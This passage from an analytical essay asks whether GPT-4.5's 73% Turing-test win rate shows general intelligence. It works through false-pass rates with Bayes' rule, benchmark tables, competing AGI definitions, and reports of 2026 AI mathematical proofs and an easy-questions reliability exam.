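Something similar may have happened in San Diego. In Hasan and colleagues' formula, brief replies, typos and lowercase letters were signs of a human witness, while slang, playful humour and idiomatic phrasing were signs of an AI. The persona prompt included instructions to use slang and a little humour. An interrogator who took slang and humour as signs of a human would often have been wrong, and Hasan and colleagues report that the interrogators' written reasons were frequently incorrect.

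The formula doesn't prove that slang helped GPT-4.5 win games. Each weight describes the effect of one trait when the other ratings stay the same, and the formula combines GPT-4.5 with five other systems, including ELIZA. Hasan and colleagues warn that individual weights are hard to interpret. A better test would vary only the amount of slang in the prompt.

### Whether ordinary judges are the right standard

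A defender of the result can reply that the Turing test relies on human judges, not statistical detectors. Turing had average interrogators in mind, not experts, and Jones and Bergen used ordinary people, as most researchers understand the test to require. If passing means that such people can't pick out the human, GPT-4.5 passed, and running a detector on the transcripts a year later doesn't change that.

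The reply is right that GPT-4.5 passed the test and that perfect statistical similarity would be an unreasonable standard for humanlikeness. A classifier could probably learn to tell the San Diego undergraduates from the Prolific workers by their topics and slang, but that wouldn't make either group less human.

The claim that the conversations were indistinguishable goes further than the claim that the machine passed. These interrogators had trouble identifying GPT-4.5 when it used the persona, but GPTZero could usually identify it from the same words. Jones and Bergen concede that a system that does significantly better than real people may, in one sense, have failed a test of indistinguishability. They answer that people also differ in how human they seem, but this doesn't show that the machine's messages were like people's.

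The right standard depends on the use. A fraudster only needs to convince the person they are chatting with, so human judgment is the right measure of that danger. A social scientist who wants to replace survey participants or social media users with simulated ones needs the text itself to be realistic. *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2025) argues that human judgment is too lenient a test for this purpose. The researchers' classifiers identified AI-written replies on X, Bluesky and Reddit with 70% to 80% accuracy, partly from their emotional tone and toxicity, even after attempts to make the replies more realistic. However, most of the models tested were small, and none was a leading commercial system.

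Such differences may not last, because once researchers can measure them, developers can train models to reduce them. Hasan and colleagues used their score to train Qwen2.5-14B, a mid-sized open model, to write more like the human witnesses. People who chatted with two models side by side and judged which seemed more human chose the trained version in about 62% of its comparisons, against 54% for the original.

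The traces are also relevant to Turing's argument that people who can't tell a machine from a human have no grounds for calling only the human intelligent. Detectors can tell the two apart, but a difference in punctuation is a poor reason to deny that a system is intelligent. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5 answered every question correctly and was distinguishable largely because it punctuated more heavily and made fewer typos than people did.

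## How much a pass can say about general intelligence

Even if GPT-4.5 passed, its pass supports the claim that it was generally intelligent only to the extent that generally intelligent machines are more likely to pass than other machines. A pass would be almost no evidence if nearly every modern chatbot could win half its games, but it would settle the question if only generally intelligent machines could.

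### Odds before and after a pass

Bayes' rule, which also lay behind Maudlin's point about imitation apples, combines the two chances:

odds after a pass = odds before × P(pass if generally intelligent) / P(pass if not)

Take a reader who gave GPT-4.5 a 20% chance of being generally intelligent before hearing about the experiment, which is odds of 1 to 4. The numbers that follow are illustrations, not estimates. Suppose that 90% of generally intelligent machines would pass, and that 60% of other machines would too:

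1/4 × 0.9/0.6 = 0.375, which is a probability of 0.375/1.375, or about 27%

Now suppose that only 5% of the other machines would pass:

1/4 × 0.9/0.05 = 4.5, which is a probability of 4.5/5.5, or about 82%

The conclusion depends on the false-pass rate, which is the chance that a machine without general intelligence passes the test. With the same experiment and the same starting point, the reader should still think that GPT-4.5 probably lacks general intelligence if that rate is 60%, but that it probably has it if the rate is 5%.

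People can also disagree about the 90%. Turing conceded that a thinking machine might fail because it was too unlike a person, and Chen and colleagues hold that general intelligence doesn't require knowledge of human culture. If only half of generally intelligent machines would pass, and 60% of other machines would too, a pass would lower the reader's 20% to about 17%. But lowering the 90% to 50% cuts the weight of the evidence by less than half, while raising the false-pass rate from 5% to 60% cuts it by a factor of twelve. Most of the dispute about the 73% result is therefore about the false-pass rate.

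Ten times as many games would measure GPT-4.5's win rate very precisely, but they wouldn't show how often machines without general intelligence pass the test. Estimating that false-pass rate would require testing other machines.

### Which findings bear on the false-pass rate

To estimate the false-pass rate, we can check whether machines that few people consider generally intelligent pass the test. ELIZA did not pass; interrogators judged it human 23% of the time. The false-pass rate was presumably close to zero for the programs of the 1960s, so a pass then would have been strong evidence of general intelligence. GPT-4.5 belongs to a class of machines that learn from an enormous amount of human writing, and these do much better. LLaMa-3.1-405B, given the same persona as GPT-4.5, met Jones and Bergen's pass rule in both populations. In their 2024 two-party study, interrogators judged even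 GPT-3.5 human half the time.

Other findings support the same conclusion. The persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's win rate without giving it any new ability. Interrogators mostly cited style and the flow of the conversation, which a machine can get right without being good at much else. Hasan and colleagues made a mid-sized model seem more human by training it to write like the human witnesses, which presumably did little to improve its science or mathematics.

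Some of the evidence favours a lower false-pass rate, meaning that fewer machines without general intelligence would pass. GPT-4.5 beat LLaMa by a wide margin with identical instructions, so the instructions alone don't produce a score of 73%. GPT-5 and LLaMa also passed in 15-minute games. Still, a two-hour interview with hand-picked judges, as in the Kurzweil–Kapor bet, would surely have a lower false-pass rate, so a pass there would be stronger evidence of general intelligence. *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (Ng, 2026) proposed the Turing-AGI Test as a replacement because the traditional test can't reliably detect AGI, which is a complaint about its false-pass rate.

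Someone who thinks that LLaMa and GPT-3.5 are generally intelligent won't count their passes as false, and so can't use them to estimate the rate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig took roughly this view of the LLMs of 2023. In their Noema essay, *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, they compared those models to ENIAC, the 1945 machine now recognized as the first general-purpose electronic computer, and wrote that generality "has already been achieved". The 73% result can't add much to the confidence of a reader who agrees. If that reader starts at 95%, a pass that multiplies the odds by 1.5 raises the figure to just under 97%.

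So the false-pass rate can't come from Turing tests alone. It takes some independent way of judging which machines are generally intelligent.

### How GPT-4.5 did on other tests

OpenAI published its own scores for GPT-4.5 on the day it released the model. The table compares them with the scores of GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3-mini. The scores for the first five tests come from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025), and the win rates come from the San Diego study.

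| Test | GPT-4.5 | GPT-4o | o3-mini (high) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (postgraduate-level science) | 71.4% | 53.6% | 79.7% |
| AIME 2024 (US school mathematics competition) | 36.7% | 9.3% | 87.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 38.0% | 30.7% | 61.0% |
| SWE-Lancer Diamond (freelance programming jobs) | 32.6% | 23.3% | 10.8% |
| MMMLU (questions in many languages) | 85.1% | 81.5% | 81.1% |
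| Win rate with the persona | 72.8% | not tested | not tested |
| Win rate without a persona | 35.5% | 21.6% | not tested |

GPT-4.5 improved on GPT-4o on every benchmark, but o3-mini solved more than twice as many of the competition math problems and was far better at repairing software. If o3-mini had also taken the San Diego test, it might well have failed, but few people would then have concluded that it was worse than GPT-4.5 at mathematics.

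GPT-4.5 was strong at conversation, the skill the Turing test rewards. OpenAI called it its "largest and best model for chat yet", said that talking to it felt more natural, and credited it with more "EQ", or emotional intelligence. OpenAI's human testers preferred its answers to GPT-4o's for 57% to 63% of queries, depending on the kind of query. Its strong result is roughly what one would expect from a model built for conversation, whether or not it was generally intelligent.

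People outside OpenAI received GPT-4.5 coolly at the time. A typical headline, on Kahn's report in Fortune, was *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5—but ‘Orion’s’ capabilities already lag competitors* (2025). Neowin's *OpenAI announces GPT-4.5, its largest and most knowledgeable model yet* reported that OpenAI did not class GPT-4.5 as a frontier model, and that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had scored 62.3% at repairing software. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warned that GPT-4.5 "won't crush benchmarks", according to *OpenAI’s GPT-4.5 Goes Big*.

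The *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025) described the model as more general-purpose than OpenAI's reasoning models, which were aimed at science and mathematics, and this was the closest OpenAI came to a claim of generality. OpenAI didn't call GPT-4.5 AGI in the announcement, and nobody else appears to have singled it out as AGI because of its science, mathematics or programming. People who already thought that LLMs had reached AGI would have included GPT-4.5, but also its predecessors. Jensen Huang's announcement in September 2026 that AGI had arrived was prompted by the launch of GPT-6 Astra, not by a Turing test. In *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived' after OpenAI unveils GPT-6 Astra*, Revell (2026) described the new model as a major advance in coding and research.

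GPT-4.5's other results don't prove that it lacked general intelligence, since most people would score close to zero on the AIME. But they gave its makers and reviewers little reason to think it was AGI.

### Four definitions

Whether a pass is a false positive depends on what AGI means. Chen and colleagues ask for breadth and depth comparable to an individual human's. Whether GPT-4.5 met that standard is arguable. It knew a lot about many subjects, but its AIME score fell well short of the gold-medal olympiad results that they cite as evidence for the expert tier, and the AIME is only a qualifying round for the US olympiad. The leading models of late 2026 meet the standard easily.

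An older definition comes from Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. In 2007 they defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula adds up the agent's performance over every environment that a computer could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment and V is the agent's expected reward there. K is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simpler environments count for more. Nobody can calculate the sum exactly, because no general method finds the shortest program. A win in a five-minute chat is evidence about V in one small group of environments and leaves the rest of the sum unknown.

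The formula also measures how intelligent a system is without setting a minimum score for AGI. It allows one to say that GPT-6 Astra is more intelligent than GPT-4.5, but not that either is AGI, unless someone chooses that minimum.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) counts a system as AGI if it matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, measured with adapted versions of the tests that psychologists give to people. The tests cover ten abilities based on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from about a century of human test results. Each ability is worth ten points, and a system must score 100 to count as AGI.

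| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

"A Definition of AGI" doesn't score GPT-4.5, but it gives GPT-4 only 27 out of 100, including zero for reasoning. Yet interrogators in the 2024 study judged GPT-4 human 54% of the time, enough to pass by the rule Jones and Bergen had set. Anyone who accepts the scorecard therefore has a clear example of a model passing without general intelligence, although that test used the two-party format, which is easier to pass than the three-party format used for GPT-4.5.

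The San Diego game left much of the scorecard untested. The witnesses couldn't see or hear anything, five minutes is too short to test long-term memory, and the software hid GPT-4.5's speed behind a typing delay. Sight, hearing, long-term memory and speed make up 40 of the 100 points. The persona prompt also instructed the model to hide much of its general knowledge.

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, considers the method a major improvement on narrow leaderboards but objects to its equal weights. A system that scored 90% on speed would gain nine points even if it could retain nothing, and Reynolds doubts that such a system deserves to be called generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes an alternative to the simple average. The choice of average matters a lot. Multiplying GPT-5's ten scores together and taking the tenth root would reduce its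 total from 57 to 0, because one of the scores is zero.

One can also object that the scoring penalizes people who can be generally intelligent. A blind person would lose most of the ten points for vision, and a patient with severe amnesia would lose those for storing memories. Chen and colleagues raise the same difficulty with the demand for a body, using Stephen Hawking as their example.

In August 2026 the website where Hendrycks and colleagues present the scorecard still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the leading models of late 2026 have no published score there. The scale is also badly suited to showing those models' most famous achievements. GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics, so even a model that proved the Riemann hypothesis could not score higher in that subject.

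Legg now uses a scale with several levels. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* describes minimal AGI as an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform, and full AGI as covering everything human minds have done, including new scientific theories and symphonies. Legg gave minimal AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028. He proposes a two-stage test. The system must first pass a broad set of typical human tasks. Teams of people then spend months looking for weak points, with access to every detail of the system, and it qualifies only if they find none.

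The San Diego game was almost the opposite of that. Each interrogator had about two and a half minutes with the machine, saw only its messages and was not looking for gaps in its abilities. In September 2026, after the release of GPT-6 Astra, Legg told the Financial Times that it was premature to declare AGI (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*). Legg and the DeepMind Institute's other directors say that today's systems still fail at some basic tasks, but they "expect those gaps to be closed soon."

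| Definition | GPT-4.5 | Leading models of late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues: breadth and depth like an individual's | Arguable | Yes |
| Legg and Hutter: achieving goals across environments | A matter of degree | Much higher, but with no threshold |
| Hendrycks and colleagues: 100 points | Not scored; the later GPT-5 got 57 | No published score |
| Legg: minimal AGI | No | Not yet, in Legg's view |

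Demis Hassabis, another of the institute's directors, proposes an even stricter test. His "Einstein Test" would check whether a system that knew only the physics of 1911 could work out general relativity (Kanchwala, 2026, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*). Chen and colleagues would place that in their superhuman tier, which they don't require for general intelligence.

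### Whether the commentary redefined AGI

Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that the claim of AGI depends on changing what the term means. In their account, AGI originally meant robust, flexible competence across many environments, including unfamiliar ones, and they cite Legg and Hutter's definition as the standard formal version. Some people later equated AGI with high scores on benchmarks, and others with the ability to do a large share of paid work. The researchers link these changes partly to commercial incentives, and they see no evidence that any system has met the original standard.

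The charge has some merit, because Chen and colleagues don't require autonomy, efficient learning or especially high reliability, and the older accounts emphasized most of these. *Turing cycles* makes a related complaint, that Chen and colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI". A reader could agree that LLMs are intelligent in a general way and still think that the term "AGI" has historically meant more than that.

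Gary Marcus, one of the three critics, had objected to falling standards for AGI before. In *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent*, he defined AGI as flexible and general intelligence with "resourcefulness and reliability comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence". He contrasted this with a standard that a system could meet by beating most untrained people most of the time.

But the original standard is less clear than the charge implies. Legg and Hutter defined intelligence as a matter of degree, so their formula can't show that a system has failed to reach AGI. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also cite the scorecard, which Marcus co-wrote, as a recent restatement of the original idea. The scorecard lists tasks for comparing an AI with a well-educated adult. It is more demanding than the commentary, chiefly about memory and perception, but it also judges a system by its performance. Marcus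 and his co-authors describe the term AGI as "a constantly moving goalpost".

Some people accuse the critics of setting the standard for AGI too high. According to Johnson, Chen and colleagues complain that the industry often bases its standards on what is profitable, and so demands perfect reliability or instant learning, which nobody expects of an individual human. The consultancy Forrester, in *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, criticizes Marcus in particular. It accepts his response to Huang's announcement, that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", but thinks the ten requirements Marcus has set out in a bet describe something closer to superintelligence.

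Forrester's own definition of AGI, published in August 2025, requires software that pursues goals across domains by learning new skills, collaborating and building tools. Forrester says GPT-6 Astra is barely over the threshold for two of these three abilities and calls collaboration the "thin leg", yet still announces that AGI is here. A definition fixed in advance is better than none, but it doesn't help much if people can declare success before a system clearly meets it.

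Chen and colleagues state their definition of AGI, so its being new doesn't make their claim false. But readers may see the words "AGI has arrived" and assume one of the stronger meanings.

### Long tasks and research mathematics

Quattrociocchi and colleagues also made the testable claims that LLMs struggle with long-horizon reasoning, lack persistent goals, and rely heavily on people to formulate tasks and to check and correct the results.

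The claim about long tasks now looks wrong. By December 2026 leading models often completed software projects that would take a skilled person a day or more. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents worked over 88 hours to produce OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which showed that the equations can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with the company's model Claude. It ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day.

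The Riemann hypothesis is well known, so critics can't say it had stayed open because few people knew about it, as they said of some Erdős problems. Their other objection, that LLMs' proofs mostly recombine known techniques, is harder to refute, because most human proofs do that too. The Navier–Stokes case also gives this objection some support. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up a method after hearing about Buckmaster's unpublished work, though OpenAI denies having seen it.

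The claim about dependence on people has held up better. People chose both problems, and by Alpöge's account Claude took the lead only near the end. Models also retain little from one task to the next. GPT-6 Astra wrote its own software tools while playing the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark on which earlier frontier models had scored about 1%. But Forrester points out that it lost what it had learned when the run ended.

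Judgements that AGI is still some way off can quickly become outdated. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd argued that models were impressively general but not yet AGI, partly because they were still worse than human experts at novel research. That reason is much less persuasive after the autumn's proofs. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) later scored 18 months of forecasts and found that most people, including Todd, had expected slower progress than occurred.

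A proof of the Riemann hypothesis is much stronger evidence of ability than a win in an imitation game. Adopting a persona could not have produced the proof, and a computer checked it, whereas a stranger had two and a half minutes to judge the game. But the proof is evidence from one field, and a system built only for mathematics might find it without being able to plan a holiday. The case for generality rests on combined results in mathematics, long software projects and unfamiliar games, and the best results in these areas came from different models.

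### Mistakes on easy questions

The best evidence of unevenness comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), in which researchers at Google tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One question shows some coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times.

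On a single try, the top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time. Kelly and colleagues were more interested in whether a model is right every time. If a model answers a question correctly in *c* of its six tries, the chance that four tries drawn at random from the six are all correct is:

C(*c*, 4) / C(6, 4)

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. A model that gets five answers out of six right is correct 83% of the time, but its chance of getting four right in a row is 5/15, or 33%. Kelly and colleagues multiplied the chances for the four variants in each group, so a model had to get 16 answers right to succeed.

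The top five models averaged 86% by this measure. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, at 92%. Claude Opus 5.5 scored only 63%, although it was less than seven points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries.

Almost three quarters of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging which way an arrow points. Giving the models more time to reason helped a great deal with mathematical questions but very little with visual ones. Unlike the models, people were most accurate on the visual questions and least accurate on the mathematical ones. In 8% of the wrong answers, the model accepted a false premise or gave the textbook solution to a well-known riddle even though a crucial detail had changed. Quattrociocchi and colleagues could fairly cite those cases as signs of pattern-matching.

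The exam is deliberately unfair to models, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. It therefore measures performance on known weaknesses rather than on typical questions. But most of the models they tested came out after they had finished writing the questions, so these weaknesses evidently persist across model generations.

It is less clear that people are more reliable. Kelly and colleagues had four people try the original question in each group without calculators or other tools, and kept the group only if at least three answered correctly. Even on the remaining questions, individual people were right 91% of the time, lower than the top models' scores on single tries.

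Nobody asked people to answer the same question repeatedly or to try the variants. If each answer independently had a 91% chance of being right, a person would get 16 in a row right only about 21% of the time. That estimate is probably too low, because the same assumption predicts 70% for GPT-6.2 Astra, whose actual figure was 92%. Models' mistakes tend to cluster on particular questions, and people's may too. Until someone tests people on repeated questions and variants, the exam is better evidence that models and people fail on different questions than that models fail more often.

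The proofs and the exam were not part of a Turing test, and the San Diego interrogators could hardly have discovered what either revealed. Their chat windows had no pictures, and they would have recognized a witness that offered to prove a famous conjecture as a machine.

The exam also has different implications under each definition. Chen and colleagues can accept every mistake in it because they hold that general intelligence is compatible with error. Under Legg's definition of minimal AGI, a question about coffee mugs that most people can answer and a leading model repeatedly gets wrong is the kind of weak point the search teams would be looking for.
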